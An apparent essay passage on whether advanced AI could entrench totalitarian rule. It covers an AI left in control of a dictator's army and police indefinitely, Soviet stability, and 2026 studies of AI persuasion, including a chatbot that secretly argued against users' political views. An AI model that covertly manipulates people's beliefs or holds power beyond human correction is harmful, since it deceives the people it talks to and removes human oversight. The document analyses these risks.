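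Advanced AI could let a dictator's rule continue after death if, as 80,000 Hours suggests, the dictator left an AI system in control of the army and police with orders to pursue the same goals forever. But the dictator would have to trust the system with the army, probably while still alive, to make sure that it worked. An AI ruler wouldn't age, though it would face its own succession problem whenever it built a more capable replacement. AI could also give one state enough military power to defeat or intimidate the others.

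In a later post on Econlib (2010), Caplan argued that the Soviet regime was most stable when its leaders were at their worst, and fell because Gorbachev's generation wasn't evil enough to keep power. In this view, Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and survived. This is compatible with Caplan's claim that most of the brutality was unnecessary, if a regime just needs to be willing to kill when challenged. It also fits the finding that Ukrainian villages hit by Stalin's famine obeyed Moscow until the threat faded. But the Soviet Union was also losing ground economically, and one collapse can't show what a harsher leader would have achieved.

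Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a highly simplified calculation. They define the outcome slightly differently, and both estimates are largely guesswork.

### Whether persuasion would replace threats

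A ruler who could change people's minds would have less need to threaten them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. People rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The table shows how much more their agreement rose than it did among people who chatted about something nonpolitical.

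| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only matched the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a nonpolitical chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

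Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A ruler would therefore have to keep repeating the arguments, which AI could do far more easily than human propagandists.

Getting people to listen may be harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot and paid them to use it. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, these arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

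The secret arguments were rare and short. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, since people whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, yet were no more persuaded. People in the secret group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

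Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be subtle, as a company afraid of losing customers might. A ruler who controlled every chatbot could be much more aggressive, because people would have no other chatbot to switch to. The ruler could also argue openly and punish people who skipped the conversation, which would secure the audience that the secret chatbot lacked. It is unclear how well this would work, since the participants in both studies had volunteered, and people forced to listen might resent it.

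Neither study tested whether people would accept a serious loss. Giving away part of a £1 bonus or changing an answer about a basic income is much easier than handing over a farm or sending a child to war. A ruler with persuasive AI might therefore need to threaten fewer people, but would probably still threaten those with the most to lose.
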